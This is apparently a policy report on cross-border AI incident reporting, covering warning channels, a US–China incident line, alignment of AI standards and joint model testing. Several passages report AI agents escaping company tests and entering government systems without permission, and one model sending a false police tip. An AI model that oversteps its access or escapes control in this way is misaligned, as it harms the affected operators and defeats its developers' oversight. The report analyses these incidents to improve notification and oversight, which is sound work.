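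The prepared channel saves 55 hours without better technology. The company has already decided which events its duty engineer may report without asking a lawyer. A duty officer in Washington has standing permission to warn London about any intrusion into critical infrastructure, and someone at the British desk answers the phone at six on a Saturday morning. Nearly half of the remaining 17 hours pass before the first alert, so once the channel is in place, the best investment would be in the company's monitoring.

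Legal deadlines would not have produced this result. A 72-hour limit that started when the engineer confirmed the break-in would expire at hour 86, after even the slow version had ended. The code of practice's two-day limit would expire at hour 62, but it applies to serious disruption of infrastructure, and the agent had not yet disrupted anything. Legal deadlines help ensure that a reluctant company eventually reports, but urgent warnings depend more on what the people on duty are allowed to do without asking permission.

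Letting the company warn the British operator or the NCSC directly would save a little more time. The main objection is that the company may not know whom to call, as OpenAI's email to Australia shows. The company could send the same short notice to Washington and to the cyber agency of the country concerned, unless an American agency had a specific reason to object.

### A short first notice

Nuclear safety offers a good model for the first message. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify "forthwith" any others that an accident may affect, to give the accident's nature, time and exact location, and to send further information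 as it becomes available. Every member must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

It is useful to send the notice separately from the explanation. OpenAI waited 29 days because it was preparing the explanation. It could have first reported only that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal, when and how it got in, and that it was no longer active. OpenAI's security team probably knew most of this on 12 August.

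In March 2011 Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 out of 7 on the nuclear severity scale. It raised the rating to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. Other countries could not have waited for the final rating. An AI notice could likewise carry a provisional urgency level that the sender may raise or lower later without embarrassment.

The nuclear comparison has limits. A government that hides a nuclear accident will usually be caught, because radiation crosses borders and sets off other countries' instruments. By contrast, the Australians apparently did not know that an agent had visited them until OpenAI wrote to them. The nuclear convention also covers only accidents that release radioactive material across a border, which excludes near-misses. An AI channel with that restriction would be much less useful, because a partner with similar test environments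 would have wanted to know about the outage before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### False alarms, backup contacts and exercises

Short early notices will sometimes be wrong. A warning is worth sending when the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the loss that an early warning would prevent, is greater than the cost of responding. Suppose a warning would prevent an attack on a substation that would cost £2 million. If the operator can respond by checking its logs for £5,000, the warning is worthwhile at any probability above 0.25 per cent. If the operator must shut down equipment at a cost of £400,000, the probability should be above 20 per cent.

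Senders who are unsure should therefore request easy, reversible steps, such as saving logs or changing passwords, and leave shutdowns until someone has confirmed the danger. The calculation leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms, which make people slower to read the next warning. Senders can limit this effect by marking each notice as suspected or confirmed and promptly withdrawing mistaken ones. After a year, the two governments could count how many warnings were right and adjust the threshold.

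Some false alarms may come from models. The Philadelphia police received a tip that no human had written, through a system meant for the public. A model that can do this could also send a government a false incident report, and so could a hostile state. Officials who receive an alarming message should call the sender back on a number they already have. Public inboxes remain useful for independent researchers, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to open such channels for outsiders. But companies that might cause an incident and agencies that might suffer one should have each other's numbers beforehand.

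Each government should list its contacts by post rather than by name. CAISI lost two directors within months, and Britain split up the department responsible for UK AISI, so a list of names from January 2026 would have been largely useless by the autumn. Each government also needs a second contact point in a different organisation. The cyber agency is the obvious choice because it already has staff working at night. One of the contact methods should not depend on the internet or on either side's ordinary email, in case the agent that caused the incident is reading messages sent that way.

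Exercises are the easiest way to test whether an urgent warning would get through. The American guidance recommends that developers run drills covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises for governments, ranging from checks that contact points answer to rehearsals of a large accident over several days. Two AI institutes could begin by sending an unannounced message on a Sunday night and recording when someone read it and when it reached a person who could switch off a system. Such a test of the Australian inbox would have shown that it was checked only once a day, before the delay mattered.

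After a real incident, the partners also have to agree when to tell the public. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. A first notice could include a time before which neither side will publish, unless people need the information sooner to protect themselves.

Companies will be more cautious about the full account than about the first notice. As Hoefer observes, a frank report of what failed and what engineers knew is also useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The 2022 American law on cyber incidents deals with this partly by barring lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report. A similar protection for AI reports would have to cover copies sent abroad, because a company's lawyers will otherwise assume that anything the American government shares with Britain or the EU may be used as evidence against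 the company. It should protect only the report, so that a company remains liable for the incident itself.

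## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which is more than the United States has publicly promised Britain or the European Union. The agreement came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. Neither government appears to have said who would receive the warnings.

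### What the two governments announced

Economic officials prepared the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on it when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the visit. The talks, in New York, covered sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Treating AI within trade consultations gave it a senior American sponsor who already met his Chinese counterparts regularly. It also exposed the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips, and a trade dispute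 had already halted Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal.

The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry followed with a one-page statement.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Topics | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
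| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

The two versions agree on nearly everything, partly because they contain little. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept the ordinary term. It seems unlikely that Washington meant only the most advanced systems, since CAISI simply replaced "AI" with "SI" in its task list. If it did, the two sides could disagree about whether an incident belonged in the channel. The two governments had also described their May summit in Beijing differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington had advertised deals while Beijing had advertised a doctrine, and called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

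On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". They apparently wrote this before the fact sheet came out that night, but their description still holds because neither government has published a signed text on AI. However, the Chinese ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

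In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary had listed none of this work. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about the channel's staff, the threshold for using it or what should happen after an alert.

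### What came of the November talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether the dialogue also met. As of 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for it, and the published accounts of Shenzhen mention no session of officials. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard that meeting as the November exchange.

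Accounts of what the leaders agreed on also differ. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

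None of these accounts mentions the incident channel. The leaders most likely reaffirmed a principle and left the channel roughly as it had been in September.

### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no second meeting. Three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued that the two governments should look to the past for ways to reduce the risk from AI incidents.

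Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute that principle, but agreeing on it took considerable diplomacy because Beijing often suspects that American proposals for reducing risk are attempts to hold China back. Both governments included the commitment in their own written accounts of the meeting. The 2026 agreement, as Bessent describes it, covers far more military decisions, but that description comes from only one side.

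Official talks then stopped. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI. Unofficial contacts had a longer history. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published by the American think tank Brookings, says that Brookings and the Tsinghua centre had brought experts together in neutral countries over five years to discuss AI in national security. Such meetings can produce shared vocabulary and useful acquaintances, but the participants can't promise that a government will respond when the other contacts it.

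### What a rival needs to hear

A warning about an AI incident helps an ally repair systems at risk, but between rivals its more urgent purpose is to stop the recipient from mistaking an accident for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could read a technical event as hostile unless both share criteria for sending a notice and an understanding of how to respond.

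Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters the computers that run a Chinese port. Chinese investigators see an intrusion from American servers moving quickly towards the cranes' control systems. If tension over Taiwan is high, they may think it is the start of a military operation. The American government could help by sending a very short message explaining that a company's agent had entered the port's network, that the government had not ordered this, when the company expected to stop the agent, and whom to call.

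The message would leave out how the agent got in, even though an ally might want that detail most, because American ports may have the same flaw. The Chinese would have to work out how it got in from their own logs. They could still check part of the message by seeing whether the activity stopped when the Americans said it would.

Beijing would have to decide how far to believe such a message without trusting the sender. Invented numbers help here. Say that Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. They also believe that Washington would report 80 per cent of real accidents, and would disguise 10 per cent of real attacks with a false report of an accident. After a warning, the probability of an accident is

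(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 89 per cent.

If they believe Washington would lie after 60 per cent of its attacks, the figure is only 57 per cent. The message therefore has some value even if the government sending it sometimes lies, as long as that government lies less often than it tells the truth.

Silence is more dangerous, because on the first set of numbers the probability of an attack rises to 82 per cent if no warning comes. But Washington can't report what a company hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice that its agent had entered an Australian government system. If the Americans would report only 20 per cent of accidents, silence should leave the probability of an attack at about 53 per cent, almost where it began. Chinese officials who expected prompt warnings could therefore greatly overestimate the probability of an attack.

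The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. Bessent described a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. It would be at least as useful if a government affected by an incident could ask whether the other side's model was involved and get an answer within an hour, even if the answer is that the other side is still checking.

### Lines that worked and calls that went unanswered

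During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, decode and translate. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, partly to save time. The two governments opened a direct line the following year. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Operators at both ends sent test messages around the clock.

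The Washington–Moscow hotline was useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but couldn't tell what they were there to do, so the message removed one possible reason to escalate while revealing almost nothing sensitive.

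The Washington–Moscow hotline did not ensure that either side told the truth. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter publicly called this false. The equipment had worked perfectly, and Carter at least learned how Moscow intended to justify the invasion.

Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in crises. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said that on the few occasions Washington had used the hotlines, they had rung for hours in an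 empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Beijing said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere.

The fault was mainly political, so better telephone equipment would not fix it. Chinese officers generally need permission from their superiors before they can discuss a crisis with foreigners, and their leaders may refuse contact to show displeasure. Some in Beijing also believe that crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast. For an AI channel to work, each leadership would have to authorise its duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message and give a provisional answer, even during a diplomatic quarrel.

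AI may give China a stronger reason to answer. Several of the best documented breakouts involved American models, so Beijing could easily be the side that needs an explanation. China also has capable developers, and may one day need to convince Washington that a Chinese agent acted by accident.

### The case against the channel and the reply

Sceptics can fairly object that neither government could verify what the other reported. China could run a cyberattack, blame a runaway AI agent and use the channel to give that claim official weight. An American warning would also reveal that a company had lost control of a model, and its timing could show how long the company took to notice. Bessent himself says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests he has little confidence in Beijing's goodwill.

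The risk of revealing weaknesses is greatest for near-misses that never leave an American laboratory. China would learn much from them and needs no reassurance about them, so Washington will probably not report them. The risk is much smaller once an AI agent is inside a Chinese network, because the victim already has evidence of the failure. The risk of false reports is harder to dismiss. Governments do have some reason not to lie, because a government caught lying would be less likely to be believed when it next gave a true warning, perhaps in an emergency.

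The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels, which would not constrain American developers, but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The channel as announced does not limit anyone's models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. A threshold for warnings would not restrict development either, so this concern is a reason to keep the channel narrow, not to oppose it.

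Supporters reply that governments can't improvise contact in a crisis. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues that nothing can replace direct engagement between governments, even if it starts modestly. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

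The nuclear record supports the case for regular contact. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange routine notices of missile launches and inspections. Russia kept sending launch notices after it suspended the New START treaty in 2023, when relations were very poor. The US–China maritime talks are less encouraging. They had been running for more than two decades when China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. Regular contact makes it more likely that a call will be answered, but Beijing has been willing to cut off contact when tension was rising.

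The AI dialogue has plenty of low-stakes material to start with. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed establishing a way to define urgent safety concerns. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests a working group that begins with low-stakes information sharing and moves on to real technical cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings would also begin by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even this. Specialists could, for example, explain how they look for a dangerous ability without saying which models have it.

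Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could each name a duty desk and order a weekly test message without settling their disputes over chips. Each government would then know within a week whether the other was answering.

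## How two countries align their technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed written specification of, for example, how to test a product or which records its maker should keep. Countries can align their AI standards in five steps: agree on vocabulary, match up their existing frameworks, measure models in the same way, take joint positions in international standards bodies, and finally accept each other's test results. Each step is harder than the one before because it leaves a government less free to set its own rules. Governments have completed work on the first two steps, but no pair appears to have reached the fifth for frontier models.

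### A shared vocabulary

In December 2022 the United States and the European Union agreed on a roadmap through their Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which has since stopped meeting. The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) set out three lines of work, each with its own expert group: common terms, cooperation on international standards and risk management tools, and monitoring of AI risks. The two sides also planned a public online hub of metrics and testing methods, but no changes to their laws. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that both sides would keep full autonomy and that the TTC would not produce standards.

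The experts produced a list of terms, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The first edition, in May 2023, defined 65 terms. After a public consultation, they amended 24 and added 13 for the second edition, published in April 2024. They took the definition of a deep fake from the EU AI Act and that of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

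The joint definition of "trustworthy AI" combines the European and American definitions. The European part requires AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and the American part lists characteristics such as security and explainability. Neither side had to give anything up, but testers can't apply the joint definition the same way everywhere because what is lawful depends on the country.

The experts left some terms "pending" because no law or official document had settled their meaning, though these may be the terms where a joint definition would have helped most. They also took the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms as a sign of emerging consensus, but there were only 34 contributions in total, so it may just mean that few people read the whole list.

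The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, cited the list's definition of accountability in its *Glossary of Terms*.

### Crosswalks

In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a crosswalk, or matching table, between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. According to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), neither government had completed such a crosswalk with another government before.

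The NIST (2023) crosswalk had only 19 rows, and they were very broad. One row matched a culture of communicating AI risk with items that included Singapore's entire chapter on fairness. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much more precise. Each of its 212 rows starts from one action in NIST's guidance on generative AI.

Crosswalks are meant to save companies money by letting them reuse work they have already done for one framework. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S* notes that the 2023 crosswalk left out AI Verify's technical tests, because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to match them with. That crosswalk therefore mainly helps companies reuse their procedures and paperwork.

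The table draws on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. One row of the 2025 version matches American action MG-4.3-003 with Singapore's process 9.5.4. "MG" stands for "Manage", one of the four functions in NIST's framework.

| | United States: MG-4.3-003 | Singapore: Accountability 9.5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider goal | Tell the people concerned about incidents and errors | Give staff clear roles and responsibilities for AI |
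| What the company does | Reports incidents as laws and regulations require | Sets up an incident management process, including ways to report as the law requires |
| Evidence | None specified | Internal documents, such as a procedure manual |

Suppose a company's medical chatbot leaks American patients' records. The company has a good manual that names the staff who handle incidents and the authorities they must notify. Having the manual is enough to tick "yes" for process 9.5.4. But the company has carried out the American action only once it has notified the authorities, because NIST gives reporting health data breaches as an example of that action. The company can use the crosswalk to find the right manual, but having the manual isn't evidence that staff followed it.

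Process 9.5.4 also appears in 14 other rows. The matching American actions include rehearsing response plans, reviewing how staff handled an incident and setting timelines for repairs. A company could have done only some of these, so a single "yes" in Singapore's checklist doesn't show that it has done them all. NIST warns on *Crosswalk Documents*, the web page that lists these tables, that a listing does not mean that either framework fully covers the other.

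### The same word for different duties

The mismatch grows when one of the texts is a law.

| Text | What reporting an incident involves | Who receives the report | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI guidance | Notifying incidents where another law requires it | The authority that the other law names | Voluntary |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Having a documented procedure for reporting | Depends on the procedure | Voluntary self-assessment |
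| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Sending details of serious incidents without undue delay | EU AI Office | Binding, with fines |

A company that told the EU AI Office it "reports incidents" in Singapore's sense would have shown only that it was prepared to report them.

"Risk" causes a subtler problem because the American and EU definitions differ. In NIST's framework, the word covers benefits as well as harms, according to the 2025 crosswalk. The EU AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer could therefore write a risk assessment that weighs a model's benefits against its dangers, which would suit NIST's framework, and still have to write a separate account of the dangers for the EU. A shared glossary can explain the difference but can't change the Act's definition.

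### Common ways to measure

The AI clause of the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal commits the two institutes to best practices in metrology. In older fields of measurement, laboratories measure the same reference sample and compare their results. For AI, two institutes could choose a public model as the sample and agree on the tasks, the prompts, the number of attempts and the grading. If their scores still differed, the cause would be a difference in their equipment or procedures, or chance.

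Two institutes need many tasks to tell whether a gap between their scores for the same model is real or due to chance. If each gives the model *n* separate tasks and it solves about half, chance alone will make their scores differ by up to roughly 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*), 19 times out of 20. To be confident that a ten-point gap is real, each institute needs about 190 tasks. For a three-point gap, each needs more than 2,100. The British and American cyber tests of 2024 used a few dozen each. Good hacking tasks are expensive to write, so pooling them may be the most useful way for two institutes to improve their measurements.

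Two governments that use the same testing method must still each decide what score is acceptable. AI Verify needs no such threshold because it does not pass or fail the systems it tests, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Britain and the United States could agree on how often a model completes a simulated attack but disagree about whether its developer should release the model.

The transatlantic work never produced common methods. In April 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then a European Commission vice-president, said that cooperation with the Americans would extend to benchmarks, methods and how to interpret each other's rules, Science Business reported. The planned joint hub of metrics does not seem to have appeared. NIST runs its own collection, the Metrology Center, which accepts outside submissions. Europeans can use it, but their governments have no formal say in its contents.

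### Joint positions in standards bodies

Two countries can align their technical standards by adopting the same international standard, so neither has to copy the other's. Each member country has one vote in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so two allies have only two votes between them. Their agreement on a position matters mostly because a draft supported by two experienced delegations is more likely to become the basis for discussion.

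The best AI example is again a vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). European standards bodies adopted it unchanged, and the national bodies of 34 countries must now implement it, including Britain's, which still belongs to the European standards organisations. Britain and the EU therefore share a formal AI vocabulary even though their AI bodies have never announced an agreement.

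The 2022 roadmap called for the US and the EU to look for international standards to work on together, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. It is hard to find a standard that resulted. The US and the UK have a clearer joint programme in telecommunications. A memorandum that NTIA announced in September 2025 covers 6G research and refers to the two governments' work in standards bodies. Part of that research concerns AI that runs mobile networks, which has little to do with testing frontier models.

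Britain has also had some success without a partner. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI and took it to ETSI, a European standards body, which issued a specification based on it that April. The interoperable security standards planned in Britain and Canada's renewed partnership, which the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026, could lead to something similar. Neither country has a binding law on frontier models, so the first practical use may be in government purchasing. For example, a Canadian department could accept a supplier's check against the British standard instead of requiring a second check.

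### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition usually means that countries accept each other's tests but keep their own rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, an American laboratory can test radio equipment against European requirements, and the European authorities accept its certificate.

That agreement has worked well only where regulators were willing to rely on each other. American and European medicines regulators now use each other's factory inspections, but the Americans first spent years assessing each EU country's inspectors. The part on electrical safety never worked, because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself.

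Recognition is harder still when only one side has binding rules. If CAISI tested a frontier model, EU officials would want to know which US requirement the model had met, but there is no federal requirement. In *Global AI Governance*, Tréhu and Jorge Ricart compared the two systems in 2024 and found that the EU had a single binding law with fines, while the United States had an executive order with many non-binding provisions. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

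The United States would also have little to offer in exchange. American developers would gain if the EU accepted tests done in the United States, but European developers face no compulsory federal test that the US government could waive. The EU AI Office would also remain responsible for enforcing the Act. If an American test was careless, the Office could fine the developer but would have no power over the tester.

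Two countries can align their standards without binding law on both sides. In 2021 Singapore and Finland agreed to recognise each other's mostly voluntary cybersecurity labels for smart devices. But each label had published criteria, so each country knew what it was accepting. The United States, Britain and Canada have no such label for frontier models.

The EU AI Act provides for recognition in one area, high-risk AI systems such as some medical devices. Article 39 allows assessment bodies outside the EU to check these systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. The article does not apply to general-purpose models, which need no certificate. However, Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Commission could perhaps appoint British specialists, which would be much simpler than negotiating a recognition agreement.

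### The EU code as a common reference

The closest thing to a shared standard for American developers is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the EU AI Office a report on each of its most powerful models. The developer must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first two overlap heavily with what CAISI and UK AISI test, so a company can use much of the same laboratory work for all three bodies. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, for which a company can reuse much of its European one.

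The code is much less useful for comparing companies. Signatories choose their own tests within broad requirements and set their own levels of acceptable risk, so their results may not be comparable. Its legal effect is also limited, because developers may rely on it only until formal European standards replace it, and those standards would give developers a stronger presumption in their favour.

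No US federal agency appears to accept the code as meeting an American expectation, and CAISI is unlikely to be the first because its instructions are to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The code has become a common reference for most leading American companies, but not for the two governments.

### One test or two

Companies mainly hope to avoid duplicate work. Gaurav Pal, an American technology executive, told reporters in 2024 that transatlantic talks might lead to "one set of standards and compliance frameworks" (Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance*). Governments would benefit too, since skilled testers are scarce and early access to a model is short.

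But a second test can also catch flaws that the first one missed. Suppose two institutes each have a 70 per cent chance of finding a certain dangerous flaw, and their methods are independent. Together they have a 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, chance of finding it. If one institute accepts the other's result instead of running its own test, the chance falls to 70 per cent. Skipping the second test is probably worth that loss for routine checks, such as whether a company keeps proper records, but not for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

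The fear that standards will drop to the weaker of the two has some basis. Makers of medical devices in the EU can choose which approved body assesses their product, and every member state accepts that body's certificate. In 2012, undercover reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph found bodies willing to approve a fictitious and obviously dangerous hip implant. The EU later tightened its rules. AI developers who could choose between a strict institute and a lenient one would also be tempted to pick the lenient one.

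Smaller countries worry more that the larger partner will write the rules. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes lawyers who thought the Technology Prosperity Deal could shape how British law develops. The Singapore crosswalk offers firmer evidence of such influence. NIST's 2024 guidance suggests using feedback to detect "subtle shifts in quality or alignment" with a community's values, and almost the same phrase appears in the version of AI Verify that Singapore released in May 2025. Several other passages are nearly identical. Singapore seems to have used NIST's text when it revised its framework, so some rows in the crosswalk match because Singapore borrowed from NIST.

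This did Singapore little harm because the framework is voluntary and the borrowed advice is sensible, but it would matter more if the rules were binding. The EU's size doesn't guarantee it the same influence either. Tréhu and Jorge Ricart note doubts that the AI Act will spread abroad as the EU's data protection law did, partly because the Act applies in phases and places specific duties on particular groups.

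Governments could avoid the worst of both problems by accepting each other's test results but judging for themselves what is acceptable. Britain, for example, could accept an American score and decide for itself whether it was too high. It could also repeat a few of the most important tests as a check.

### What governments have kept up since 2025

| Product | Latest known activity | Condition in late 2026 |
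|---|---|---|
| US–EU list of terms | Second edition, April 2024 | Lapsed |
| US–EU hub of metrics | None found | Apparently never built |
| NIST's crosswalk to EU law | January 2023 | Out of date, since it covers only the proposed Act |
| US–Singapore crosswalk | May 2025 | Usable, with no later version on NIST's list |
| NIST's crosswalks to ISO standards | August 2025 | Usable |
| US–UK metrology clause | September 2025 | Uncertain, because the wider deal has only partly resumed |
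| EU code of practice | EU enforcement powers since August 2026 | In active use |
| UK–Canada security standards | October 2026 | Planned |

The US–EU products have fared worst. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, warned that the Council's non-binding nature would limit its effect. That explains only part of the decline, since the Singapore crosswalk was just as voluntary and gained a new edition four months into President Trump's second term. The Singapore work also had an agency responsible for it, IMDA, which maintains AI Verify anyway and wants foreign companies to use it. The joint US–EU term list depended on experts whose forum stopped meeting. The timeline of transatlantic AI statements kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, ends in April 2024.

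Even the crosswalks in good condition will need revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. Several rows of the Singapore crosswalk concern fairness and environmental well-being. If NIST makes the same cuts in its generative AI guidance, those rows will have no American counterpart, and someone will have to recheck the other 200 or so.

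## Bilateral or multilateral coordination: what each gains and loses

The United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Singapore have bilateral links on AI safety and also belong to the International Network, a group of ten government AI bodies. In the autumn of 2026, most of their leaders also signed wider calls for control of frontier models. Bilateral and multilateral work draw on the same few testers and diplomats, so governments have to decide which work to do in pairs and which in larger groups.

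### The International Network since 2024

The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described a plan for the new safety institutes to share good practice and evaluation data and write compatible guidelines for safety testing. Ten members launched the Network in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The membership is the same today and does not include China or India.

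Members ran three joint testing exercises in the first year.

| Exercise | Participants | What they tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| First half of 2025 | Nine members, with Singapore leading | Two openly distributed models, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automatic graders were not equally reliable in every language |
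| Mid-2025 | Nine members, with Singapore and the UK leading | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mostly lessons about how to test agents, not rankings of models |

The United States is the only member missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

British and American testers could not easily have done the multilingual work alone. The ten languages included Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and a speaker of each language has to judge whether a translated request keeps its meaning and whether the answer is harmful. The results also matter to English speakers, because if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but helps in another language, anyone with translation software can get that help.

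However, the exercises seem to have used only models already available, unlike the British and American tests of late 2024. The Network doesn't appear to have published a fourth exercise, and it has since concentrated on guidance.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name left out "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

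This probably helped keep the United States in the group. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 NIST announced that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. CAISI has instructions to resist foreign regulation, so membership of a body that wrote safety rules would be awkward, but measurement is the speciality of its parent agency, NIST.

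AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement and five open questions from the San Diego talks. Some of the agreed points, such as having a clear purpose for each evaluation, would draw few objections from testers. Others require real work, including estimating uncertainty, checking transcripts for faults and testing in different languages. The members did not settle whether a test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or which information evaluators should share.

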